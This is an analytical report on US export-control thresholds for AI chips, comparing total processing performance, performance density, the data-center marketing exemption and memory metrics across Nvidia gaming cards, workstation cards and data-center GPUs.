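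Nvidia made the RTX 4090D by switching off whole processor blocks, which removed ordinary units as well as matrix units. In the same 3DMark tests, it scored 11 to 16 percent lower than the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090D scored at least 33 percent higher than the RTX 4090, even though its TPP is 10 percent lower. Game speed can therefore rise from one generation to the next while TPP falls.

Direct comparisons of the RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D in AI work are much harder to find than graphics tests. The RTX 5090D's performance loss should approach 29 percent in training and other work that keeps the matrix units busy. The loss should be much smaller when one person uses a chatbot on the card, because memory bandwidth usually limits that work and both cards have the same memory. Seven RTX 5090Ds provide roughly the same total TPP as five RTX 5090s, so matching that total costs about 40 percent more if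 the cards are the same price. The equivalent increase for the RTX 4090D is about one-eighth.

### Games that use matrix units

One objection is that games increasingly use AI too. Nvidia's DLSS software runs neural networks on the matrix units to enlarge low-resolution images and generate extra frames. DLSS 4 could add up to three frames for each conventionally drawn frame, and Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 50 Series* page now advertises up to five. DLSS 4 also introduced image models with twice as many parameters as before.

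Eight-bit number formats have become important for upscaling games. DLSS 4.5, which Nvidia released in January 2026, uses 8-bit floating-point numbers for its upscaling model. The RTX 20 and 30 series have no hardware for that format, so the new model reduces their frame rate by a larger percentage. AMD designed its competing software, FSR 4, around the 8-bit floating-point hardware in its RX 9000 cards. A version that uses 8-bit integers can run on older AMD cards, but it slows games down more.

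A card can run these features with a TPP well below the limit of 4,800. The RTX 5070, a cheaper card of the same generation, has a TPP of about 1,980 and can also run DLSS 4 and generate the extra frames. The RTX 5090D has 2.4 times that TPP. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX 5090D vs RTX 4090* describes a leaked early review in which the RTX 5090D performed almost exactly as Nvidia had promised with all the DLSS 4 features at their maximum. This is weak evidence because the reviewer hid the frame rates, but it is consistent with the RTX 5070's specifications.

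Games could need more low-precision throughput if developers adopt neural shaders, small networks that replace parts of the conventional graphics program. A limit on matrix units will slow games more as these networks take over more of the drawing. Nvidia expects neural shaders to become the main type of shader, and in one of its demonstrations they reduced the memory for a scene's materials from 1,110 to 333 megabytes. Another technique, Neural Radiance Cache, trains small networks on lighting data while the game runs, so even a ban on training would affect some graphics. When the RTX 5090 came out, neural shaders existed only in demonstrations, according to Signal65's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Performance Analysis*.

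Some people also use gaming cards to run AI models at home. Nvidia reports that a popular image generator takes 15 seconds per picture on an RTX 4090 at 16 bits and just over five seconds on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. A limit on matrix throughput slows hobbyists and small studios as well as companies training models.

### Limits in silicon, firmware and drivers

How long a matrix limit lasts depends on where the maker puts it. The maker can permanently disable circuits in the silicon, as in the RTX 4090D. It can also put the limit in firmware, which is software stored on the card, and design the card to reject versions it has not approved. If the limit is in the driver, which runs on the owner's computer, a skilled user can replace or alter the driver.

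Early reports suggested that software limits the RTX 5090D. Before the card's release, AleksandarK's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D "China Edition"* described it as a regular RTX 5090 with modified firmware. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* relays a forum user's account of restrictions in the driver and presumably also the firmware. By that account, the card slows down after three seconds if it detects AI work, cryptocurrency mining or the use of several cards together. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not explained how it limits the card when it announced it.

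A uniform cut in matrix speed slows every program that uses the matrix units, including DLSS. A lock that detects certain programs can leave games at full speed, but it has to distinguish a network that enlarges images from one that generates text, and both consist largely of matrix multiplication. Programmers can also try to evade the lock by making their software look like a game.

In 2021 Nvidia added a limiter to many of its gaming cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down, because miners were buying cards that players wanted. Users eventually found ways around it. A company assembling thousands of gaming cards for AI would have at least as much reason to remove a similar limit, and it could use the same workaround on all of them.

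The US rule does not clearly address the risk of unlocking, because it relies on the maker's published speed. If the RTX 5090D's limit is only software, its circuits could still reach a TPP of 6,704, and BIS could do little about an unlocked card already in China. A stricter rule could count the full speed of the circuits unless the maker had permanently disabled them. To sell a card like the RTX 5090D under that rule, Nvidia would have to disable matrix units while keeping the ordinary units beside them.

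## Performance density

Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of its advanced logic dies in square millimeters. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a chip can contain one or more. US rules use density to extend export controls to data center chips with a TPP below 4,800. Switching off matrix units lowers a chip's density along with its TPP, because the idle circuits still take up space on the die.

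### Which silicon counts

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a chip's applicable area as the total area of its logic dies made with a process that "uses a non-planar transistor architecture." In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon surface, usually as a thin fin, instead of lying flat as in older, planar transistors. This allows smaller transistors that leak less current. CSET notes that non-planar processes are typically those of 16 nanometers or below. If planar dies counted too, a maker could lower a chip's performance density by adding a cheap planar die that did nothing.

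According to CSET, a BIS official said at a November 2023 briefing that the entire area of a logic die counts when calculating performance density, including its caches, which are small, fast memories built into the processor. Separate memory stacks, such as the HBM beside an H100, do not count because they aren't logic dies. Counting them would also have encouraged chipmakers to add memory, which would have lowered a chip's density while making it more useful for AI. BIS controls memory stacks sold on their own under a separate paragraph of 3A090, based on their bandwidth per square millimeter.

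CSET interprets the rule as counting all the chips on a circuit board together, even if they come in separate packages, which is broader than the wording of the TPP formula suggests. Under this interpretation, a board with two identical chips has twice the TPP of one chip but the same performance density, because the chip area also doubles.

### Why BIS added it

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips." If Nvidia divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. But each would still have the H100's density of 19.4, so a density limit would cover all four.

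A TPP limit of 1,600 alone would cover recent chips, but it would also cover old server chips such as the V100, Nvidia's top data center chip of 2017. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 815 square millimeters, so its density is only about 2.5. Newer manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into each square millimeter and usually use less energy to do it. By adding a density threshold, BIS could lower the TPP limit for recent chips without restricting the V100.

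The workaround is still possible with very small chips. If Nvidia divided the H100 into ten, each piece would have a TPP of 1,583, which the entry does not cover at any density. The buyer would have to connect ten chips in place of one and lose some speed moving data between them.

### The tiers of 3A090

The table lists the four tiers and what the 2023 rule required for exporting a data center chip to China.

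| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Ordinary license |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Ordinary license |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 | Advance notice, unless BIS objects |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 | Advance notice, unless BIS objects |

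Paragraph b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, but a chip that reaches 4,800 falls under a.1 anyway. BIS treated the b tiers more leniently because it thought that only "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use such chips to train large AI systems. The 5.92 threshold is just below the A100's density of 6.0. BIS probably chose it to catch smaller chips at least as advanced as the A100.

These numbers were unchanged when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted the entry in February 2025. Like the 4,800 threshold, they still appear to be in force, since Morrison Foerster's overview of the November 2026 rule lists no change to them. BIS's January 2026 policy on case-by-case review does not use density, so the H200 can qualify even though its density is more than three times the 5.92 threshold.

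### One die design, two scores

Nvidia makes both the RTX 4090 and the L20 from a die design called AD102, which measures about 609 square millimeters.

1. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285. Dividing by 609 gives a density of about 8.7.
2. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912. Dividing by 609 gives a density of about 3.1.

The L20 is 72 percent as fast as the RTX 4090 on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a reduction Nvidia could achieve by switching off processor blocks or lowering the clock speed. On 8-bit matrix work, it is only 36 percent as fast, exactly half that ratio, so Nvidia must also have halved the rate of the matrix units relative to the rest of the chip. The idled circuits still count toward the chip area used to calculate performance density.

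The L20 was one of three data center chips that Nvidia prepared for China after the 2023 rule. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists their scores, and each chip falls just below a different threshold.

- The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It avoids paragraph b.1 because its TPP is 1 percent below 2,400.
- The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.13. It avoids paragraph b.2 because its density is 2 percent below 3.2.
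- The L2 has a TPP of 1,544 and a density of 5.2. It avoids every tier because its TPP is 3.5 percent below 1,600.

The size of the die determines which line matters. For any given area, the four tiers imply a highest TPP that a data center chip can have without being controlled:

| Counted die area (square millimeters) | Highest uncontrolled TPP | Nvidia's export model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Just under 1,600 | L2 (294) |
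| 500 to 750 | Just under 3.2 × area | L20 (609) |
| 750 to 1,500 | Just under 2,400 | H20 (814) |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | Just under 1.6 × area | None |
| Over 3,000 | Just under 4,800 | None |

Nvidia took three existing die designs and reduced the performance of each to just under the maximum allowed for its size. The L2 uses the same design as the L4, an older server card that falls in the strict a.2 tier because it has a TPP of 1,936 and a density of 6.6. A 20 percent cut in speed was enough to move the product from an ordinary license requirement to no control.

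The tiers increased the number of chips needed for the workaround. With only the 4,800 limit, a buyer could match the TPP of one H100 with 3.3 chips just below that limit. With H20s, the buyer needs 6.7. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that under the 2025 rules, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one that Nvidia could freely export. The gap fell to 3.54 times when the government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200.

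### Gaming cards

The next table ranks the test chips by density and adds two cheaper gaming cards, the RTX 5070 and RTX 5060. The last column is based only on the numbers in 3A090, not on the product's purpose. The B300's area is an estimate based on its two dies, which are each close to the largest size current equipment can print. The Mac Studio is missing because Apple does not publish the area of its chips, but its TPP is too low for any tier.

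| Product | TPP | Die area (square millimeters) | Performance density | Tier by numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 1,600 | about 37 | a.1 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | a.1 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | about 8,000 | 750 | 10.7 | a.1 |
| RTX 5080 | about 3,600 | 378 | 9.5 | a.2 |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 750 | 8.9 | a.1 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | a.1 |
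| RTX 5070 | about 1,980 | 263 | 7.5 | a.2 |
| RTX 5060 | about 1,230 | 181 | 6.8 | None |
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | a.1 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.2 | None |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | None |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |

Every gaming card in the table has a higher performance density than the A100, which is made with an older manufacturing process. This includes the RTX 5060, one of the cheapest cards in its series. Nvidia builds its gaming cards from the same basic processor blocks, so a small card has fewer matrix units but also less silicon. The RTX 5080 scores higher than the RTX 5090 because it has a faster clock and Nvidia enables all of its processor blocks.

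A density limit of 5.92 on its own would misclassify five of the nine gaming cards and data center chips in the main test set. It would cover the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 but not the H20 or L20. The best density limit would misclassify three, the same as the best TPP limit. A density limit of about 15 would separate the H100 and its successors from all the gaming cards, but so would a TPP limit of 10,000, which doesn't require knowing the die area.

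Combining density with a minimum TPP of 1,600 excludes the RTX 5060 but not the RTX 5070 or RTX 5080, which both meet the thresholds in paragraph a.2. Those two cards are excluded only by the exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. BIS added this exemption so that the new tiers would not cover more and more of these products over time. Density is therefore useful for sorting data center chips by how advanced they are, but excluding gaming cards requires another test.

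Density can also understate how powerful an AI chip is. AMD's MI325X has about 30 percent more TPP than the H100, but it stacks eight processor dies on four larger dies that handle memory and communication. Outside estimates put their total area at roughly 2,400 square millimeters, all of which counts, so the chip's density is about 8.7, the same as the RTX 4090's. The MI325X still needs a license because of its TPP, but a smaller chip with the same layout would look less advanced than it was.

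### Bigger dies and idle circuits

A density limit gives chipmakers a reason to use more silicon than the computing requires. A data center chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimeters of silicon to avoid all controls. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 needs 3,000 square millimeters, which is more than the combined area of three of the largest dies that current equipment can print.

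The simplest way to provide the area is to take a large die and disable part of it, as Nvidia did. Buyers then pay for a lot of disabled silicon. The H100 uses about 50 square millimeters per 1,000 TPP and the RTX 4090 about 115, while the L20 uses about 320 and the H20 about 340. Large dies also cost more per working square millimeter because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, smaller dies are generally more likely to be free of defects. If defects occur at random at a rate of one per 10 square centimeters, about 75 percent of L2-sized dies will have none, compared with about 44 percent of H20-sized dies.

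Disabling circuits recovers some of this loss, since a maker that has to switch off most of the matrix units can choose the faulty ones. Customers also pay for more than silicon. The calculations by Del Sozzo and colleagues imply that the H200 provides 6.7 times as much TPP per square millimeter as the H20, but only twice as much per dollar. The H20's price also reflects its fast memory, which the density formula leaves out.

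Electricity adds to the cost. Tom's Hardware lists a power rating of 400 watts for the H20 and 275 watts for the L20. Per unit of TPP, the H20 uses almost four times as much power as the 700-watt H100, and the L20 uses 1.7 times as much as the 450-watt RTX 4090. These extra costs are part of the purpose for a government trying to slow AI training abroad, but they would be harder to justify for gaming cards. To bring the RTX 5080 below a density of 5.92, Nvidia would have to cut its TPP by 38 percent or enlarge its die by 61 percent, which would make the card slower or more expensive for players.

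A designer could fill the extra area with cache, which counts in full toward the chip's area and reduces how often the processor waits for data from memory. Nvidia has already done this to a small extent. The L20 has 96 megabytes of its largest type of cache, compared with 72 on the RTX 4090, and the H20 has 60, compared with 50 on the H100. A company designing a chip for this rule from the beginning could add much more, and the chip would be better at training than expected from its TPP and density.

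Low-density chips also take up more of the world's limited capacity for making advanced chips. Under the January 2026 policy, exporters to China must certify that their production will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. A density limit works against that goal, since supplying the same total TPP with H20s takes 6.7 times as much advanced silicon as with H200s.

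## The test of being designed or marketed for data centers

US export rules do not restrict most gaming cards because their makers do not design or market them for data centers. Entry 3A090 would cover even the mid-range RTX 5070 based on performance alone. Note 2 to the entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in 2023, excludes such cards. The note makes a product's legal status depend on its purpose, but the entry does not define "designed or marketed."

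### Note 2 step by step

An exporter can apply the note in four steps.

1. Calculate the product's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. If they fall below every tier, 3A090 does not cover the product, whatever its purpose.
2. Otherwise, ask whether the maker designed or marketed the product for data centers. Either one is enough to lose the exemption, so a card designed for games but advertised for servers counts as a data center chip.
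3. If the maker did neither and the TPP is below 4,800, the product is outside the entry. The exporter needs no license under 3A090 and does not have to tell BIS about the sale.
4. If the maker did neither but the TPP is 4,800 or more, the product stays in the entry. The exporter can use a license exception, which requires advance notice for sales to China.

The table shows what 3A090 requires for exporting each card to China, depending on the answer to the second step.

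| Product | TPP | Performance density | If designed or marketed for data centers | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | about 8,000 | 10.7 | Ordinary license | Notice |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 8.9 | Ordinary license | Notice |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Ordinary license | Notice |
| RTX 5090D | about 4,750 | 6.3 | Ordinary license | Nothing |
| RTX 4090D | about 4,707 | 7.7 | Ordinary license | Nothing |
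| RTX 5080 | about 3,600 | 9.5 | Ordinary license | Nothing |
| RTX 5070 | about 1,980 | 7.5 | Ordinary license | Nothing |
| RTX 5060 | about 1,230 | 6.8 | Nothing | Nothing |

Whether a card is designed or marketed for data centers changes the legal status of every card except the RTX 5060. Under Note 4, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted it in 2025, a chip that Note 2 excludes does not make the computer containing it a controlled item, so a gaming PC with an RTX 5080 is also exempt.

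The last column contains no regular licenses because, as CSET points out, chips outside the data center category never need one under these rules. If Nvidia sold a gaming card with the TPP of an H100, exporters could still use the notice procedure, and only an objection from BIS would stop the sale.

### Notice for the fastest cards

BIS described the Notified Advanced Computing license exception as one for consumer-grade chips with AI capabilities, but it also covers the weaker tier of data center chips. The agency expected about 3,000 notices a year and a total of 950 hours of paperwork, or 19 minutes per notice.

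The form has become longer since then. The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* still required only the TPP, the performance density and evidence of the product's purpose. By December 2025, according to the Bureau's *Part 740*, exporters also had to state the memory bandwidth, list the buyer's approvals from the past 12 months and say whether the cards would go into a computing cluster. If so, they had to give the cluster's total TPP and say whether outside parties, such as cloud customers, would use it. The cluster questions concern the buyer's plans, which Note 2 does not cover.

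BIS has also widened the group of buyers for which exporters must file a notice. Under the 2023 rule, in an example from CSET, an exporter could send RTX 4090s to a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu without a license. Later versions of the rule require notice for shipments to any company headquartered in China, wherever the cards go. After a legal import, the owner can generally resell the card inside China without notifying BIS.

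A notice does not guarantee approval. In its coverage of BIS's December 2023 guidance, the legal news site JD Supra reported that the agency would review each transaction for security concerns and could still require a license for a product that met all the technical conditions. Exporters also can't use the exception if a separate rule requires a license, for instance because the buyer is on the government's list of restricted companies.

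The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 both qualify for the NAC process as long as they count as gaming cards, but the process is poorly suited to retail sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's filing guidance, *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, limits each notice to one end user and does not allow a distributor to be a party. Gaming cards normally reach players through distributors and shops, and nobody can name those players 25 days in advance. An exporter could use a notice to sell a batch of RTX 5090s to one animation studio, but could hardly use one to supply shops in Shanghai.

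This probably helps explain why Nvidia designed the RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D to stay below 4,800. Outsiders cannot easily check how often BIS accepts notices for the original cards, because US law restricts what it may disclose about companies' filings. For ordinary Chinese gamers, the 4,800 threshold appears to matter more than the exception for cards above it.

### What counts as evidence

CSET reports that BIS and compliance lawyers look for evidence in the hardware, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections that only a data center would need, and in the maker's press releases and public data sheets. A notice must include such documents, so they are often the main evidence.

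A card can be marketed for AI without being marketed for data centers. Nvidia, for example, promotes the RTX 5090 for running advanced AI models on a personal computer. As worded, Note 2 allows such advertising, even though the same arithmetic is useful in a server.

The test also has to apply to finished products rather than chip designs. The RTX 4090 shares its die design with the L20, and the RTX 5090 shares its design with a server card, so both gaming cards would count as data center products if one such product were enough to classify a whole design. In practice, the test separates products with the same silicon based on things like their coolers, connectors and marketing materials.

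Nvidia's software license supports the claim that its gaming cards are not for data centers. IAPS notes that the license for Nvidia's consumer driver, the program that lets a computer use the card, prohibits data center use. Nvidia introduced this restriction in late 2017, with an exception for blockchain processing. It had a commercial reason, since companies were buying gaming cards instead of its much more expensive server products.

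The license is weaker as a barrier because it is a contract between Nvidia and the user. A Chinese company that ignores it breaks Nvidia's terms but not necessarily US export law, and Nvidia would have to discover the breach and act on it. IAPS suggests that GPU makers should also void the warranty on cards they suspect are in data centers in countries of concern, and publicly refuse support or software updates. That might matter to a small cloud company, but a buyer with thousands of cards and its own engineers could budget for failures and keep using an old driver.

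### Workstation cards

The RTX PRO 6000 is hard to classify because its customers include companies doing serious AI work on desktop workstations. Its TPP is about 20 percent higher than the RTX 5090's, and it has three times as much memory. Nvidia also sells a server edition that relies on the server's fans for cooling. That edition is plainly a data center product and needs an ordinary license for China. BIS's January 2026 policy could allow case-by-case review of applications because the edition's TPP is far below 21,000.

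In early 2024, Nvidia introduced a reduced workstation card, the RTX 5880 Ada, with a TPP of about 4,430 and a density of about 7.3. If workstation cards counted as data center chips, that card would still have needed an ordinary license, and reducing its performance would have achieved nothing. Nvidia evidently considers workstation cards exempt below a TPP of 4,800. By the same reasoning, the workstation edition of the RTX PRO 6000 needs only a notice.

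Nvidia makes a 300-watt edition of the RTX PRO 6000 for workstations that hold up to four of the cards. Four together have a TPP of about 28,000, nearly that of two H100s. One such workstation in an engineer's office fits the purpose of the exemption, but a room with 200 of these workstations is effectively a data center, even though the cards are designed and marketed in the same way.

### Gaming cards refitted for servers

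According to news reports that IAPS cites, some Chinese workshops upgrade the memory on gaming cards and change the cards' shape so that they fit into servers. The usual gaming card is poorly suited to a server because its large cooler takes up several slots and blows hot air around inside the case.

The refit does not make the original export illegal. The maker had designed and marketed the card for games when it left the factory, and Note 2 does not cover what a later owner might do to it. The status of the rebuilt card is less clear, because the note does not specify whose design or marketing counts. CSET's account refers to the chip designer. If a workshop's advertisements counted too, a refitted RTX 4090D would go from being uncontrolled to needing an ordinary license, and reselling it within China could be a violation, though BIS has little chance of enforcing that against a workshop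 in Shenzhen.

The same question arises for server builders outside China who use unmodified cards. Suppose a company puts eight RTX 5080s into a rack server and advertises the server to data centers. The cards have a combined TPP of about 28,800, but each is on its own circuit board and stays below 4,800. If only Nvidia's marketing counts, Note 2 exempts the cards, and Note 4 then exempts the server. If the builder's marketing counts, each card falls in the strictest tier. The wording supports either answer, so a cautious exporter would ask BIS before shipping.

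### General-purpose processors

For general-purpose processors (CPUs), the test is instead too broad and covers products that BIS probably never had in mind. A CPU runs a computer's ordinary programs, and in an AI server it typically coordinates four or more AI chips. BIS left CPUs out of its list of examples for 3A090 but included them in a broader, weaker control that it updated at the same time. But 3A090's wording covers any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit that reaches the thresholds.

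Some CPUs now reach the control thresholds because designers have started to build matrix units into their cores. CSET reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data center processors appeared to need a notice for China, while three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full license. Intel markets Xeons for data centers, so Note 2 can't exempt them, even though CSET's researchers knew of CPUs being used mainly for inference rather than for training new models.

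CPU makers rarely publish the speed that the TPP formula requires, so CSET calculates it by multiplying the operations per core in each cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores that can each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle.

- At 2.9 billion cycles per second, its rated speed with all cores boosted, it performs about 380 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is about 3,040 and its density about 2.0, so it needs a notice.
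- At its base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density about 1.3, so it is free.

The regulation refers to the theoretical maximum, which favors using the boosted speed. CSET uses that speed where it can, but still recommends that BIS issue guidance on which speed to use.

If CPUs were exempt, Chinese companies could use them for inference and free their scarce AI chips for training. But controlling CPUs may not achieve much, since CSET expects Intel and AMD to disable the matrix or vector circuits in versions for China. Intel disabled a vector feature of its 2021 desktop chips for other reasons, first in software and then permanently in the silicon. Controls could also push Chinese buyers toward domestic CPUs, and China provided 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023.

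### The search for a better definition

When BIS published the rule in 2023, it asked the public how to cover only chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems, and how to define more specifically which chips are not designed or marketed for data centers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the trade group for US chipmakers, filed comments on the rule in January 2024. BIS reprinted Note 2 in February 2025 without making the definition more specific. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended 3A090 again but changed only dates that affect chip designers.

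IAPS advised BIS to keep the test until it can be replaced with a technical definition that chip designers can't easily get around. In the meantime, the vagueness of "designed or marketed" is useful because companies can't be sure where the line is and BIS can look at the product as a whole.

The vagueness also makes the test easier to get around, because the seller produces most of the evidence and changing a brochure costs much less than changing a chip. According to CSET, BIS adopted the test on the assumption that gaming cards would be hard to use in data centers. IAPS examined that assumption and concluded that a buyer willing to do substantial engineering work could probably manage the problems with drivers, card shapes and support. If that is right, Note 2 exempts some hardware because of how its maker sells it rather than what it can do.

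Commercial incentives limit the abuse, at least for now. Nvidia earns far more from a data center chip than from a gaming card. Because its advertisements are visible everywhere, it would lose better-paying customers elsewhere if it stopped marketing a server product to data centers in order to sell it freely in China. IAPS warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way for GPU makers to reach the Chinese AI market. A company could then make its gaming cards steadily better at AI without marketing them for servers.

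IAPS proposes that BIS refuse the license exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads, and require exporters to investigate their buyers as a condition of using the exception. Both measures would strengthen the test, but only for cards that need the exception. An RTX 5090D with a TPP of 4,750 does not need it, so neither measure would affect that card.

Chip factories may never see how a chip is marketed, so BIS has stopped relying on marketing in its rule for them. Its 2025 presumption treats the advanced processors they make as data center chips unless the factories can show otherwise, for instance by counting transistors. BIS also treats the type of memory here as a clue to what a chip is for, so the usual limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The RTX 5070's chip,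 with about 31 billion transistors, will fall under the limit in 2027, while the RTX 5080's, with about 46 billion, will still need a statement from Nvidia.

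## Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

Memory capacity determines how large a model a card can train or run on its own, while memory bandwidth mostly affects how fast it can generate text. Either metric separates the consumer cards from the AI chips in the test set better than total processing performance (TPP) does, because games need far less memory than large AI models. US rules on AI chips used neither metric until 2025, when the government restricted Nvidia's H20 because of its high memory and interconnect bandwidth.

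### Sixteen bytes per parameter

In the usual method of training with 16-bit numbers, the computer stores about 16 bytes (128 bits) for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit copy of the parameter that the matrix units use
- 2 bytes for the gradient, an estimate of how a small change in the parameter would alter the model's error
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy, which can register adjustments too small for the 16-bit copy
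- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which the training algorithm Adam uses to choose the size of each adjustment

A 32 GB card such as the RTX 5090 can hold the training state of about 2 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, needs about 112 GB, or four such cards. The practical limits are lower because the card also has to store intermediate results for the examples it is processing. Running a trained model takes much less memory. The 7-billion-parameter model fills 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter and only 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so a gaming card can run many models that it could not train alone.

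Developers can reduce the 16 bytes to 10 by storing Adam's averages in 8 bits. Moving the averages and the master copy to the computer's main memory leaves only 4 bytes on the card, but slows training because the data has to travel back and forth. Training in 4 bits saves little. Nvidia's method shrinks the working copy from 2 bytes to half a byte but still keeps the master copy in 32 bits, so the total would only fall to about 14.5.

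No single chip holds the training state of a leading model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* would need 8,800 GB, the combined memory of 110 H100s or 275 RTX 5090s. Developers already use thousands of chips to finish such runs in a reasonable time, and they can divide the training state among them. In 2022 Google trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, each with 32 GB of memory, the same as an RTX 5090. A chip with little memory can therefore help train a very large model if its links to other chips are fast enough.

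### A limit on capacity

The table ranks the test chips by bandwidth, using the makers' specifications. The fourth column divides each capacity by 16 bytes.

| Product | Memory type | Capacity (GB) | Parameters in training (billions) | Bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | HBM | 288 | 18 | 8,000 |
| H200 | HBM | 141 | 8.8 | 4,800 |
| H20 | HBM | 96 | 6 | 4,000 |
| H100 | HBM | 80 | 5 | 3,350 |
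| A100 (80 GB version) | HBM | 80 | 5 | 2,039 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | GDDR | 96 | 6 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR | 32 | 2 | 1,792 |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR | 24 | 1.5 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5080 | GDDR | 16 | 1 | 960 |
| L20 | GDDR | 48 | 3 | 864 |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | Shared | up to 512 | 32 | 819 |

A capacity limit of 40 GB would correctly separate the three gaming cards from the six data center chips, whereas the best TPP limit misclassifies three of the nine. The 40 GB limit would also have little effect on players, since few games need more than 16 GB.

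A memory capacity limit looks worse once desktop computers with shared memory are included. A limit of 80 GB would cover the H100, but also the Mac Studio, which Apple sold with up to 512 GB when it introduced the M3 Ultra version in 2025. It would also cover small desktops with 128 GB, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark and machines with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor. Raising the limit does not help, because any limit high enough to exclude the largest Mac would also exclude the B300.

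The Mac could hold the training state of a 32-billion-parameter model, more than six times what an H100 can hold, but it is far too slow to train one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and developers often use at least 20 tokens per parameter. For 32 billion parameters, that is about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. At 28 trillion operations per second, the Mac would need about 140 years. A capacity limit therefore has to be combined with a minimum arithmetic speed, or it will restrict personal computers that are too slow to train large models.

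Counting only memory inside the chip's package would not solve the problem. For case-by-case review of exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already asks applicants for their chips' "copackaged DRAM capacity", though it sets no limit on it. DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory, includes HBM and GDDR. Apple mounts the Mac's memory in the same package as the processor, so all 512 GB could count. None of the RTX PRO 6000's 96 GB of GDDR would count, because it sits on the circuit board around the chip.

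Makers can also change memory capacity without redesigning the processor. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, use the same chip design and have the same memory bandwidth. Nvidia gives the RTX 5090 sixteen 2 GB memory chips, for 32 GB in total, and the RTX PRO 6000 thirty-two 3 GB chips, for 96 GB, with half of them on the back of the board. Workshops have also enlarged the memory on some gaming cards after sale. A maker could instead sell a fast AI chip with only 32 GB. PaLM shows that a company with enough such chips and good links between them could still train a large model.

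### When a chip waits for its memory

A chip's memory bandwidth is the number of data wires to its memory times the speed of each wire, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. The RTX 5090 has 512 wires that each carry 28 billion bits per second, so its bandwidth is 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB per second.

Whether a chip's memory bandwidth is high enough depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each byte it reads. Each second, an H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes, or about 295 operations per byte. If a program needs fewer operations per byte, the matrix units are idle part of the time because data arrives too slowly. Above that ratio, arithmetic is the bottleneck and faster memory would not help much.

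Text generation for a single user is an extreme case of a task limited by memory bandwidth. The model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read nearly all the parameters for each one. A 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the H100's matrix units are busy about 0.3 percent of the time. The maximum speed is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up 16 GB, the limits are about 250 tokens per second on an H20, 209 on an H100, 112 on an RTX 5090 and 51 on the Mac.

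Training processes thousands of tokens together, so the chip can use each parameter thousands of times after reading it once. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion operations. At 16 bits per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes. That is roughly 1,365 operations per byte, well above the point at which memory bandwidth would limit any of the test chips. Some steps in training, such as adjusting the parameters, involve little arithmetic and depend on bandwidth. Halving the H100's bandwidth would halve its speed at generating text for one user but barely slow its large matrix multiplications.

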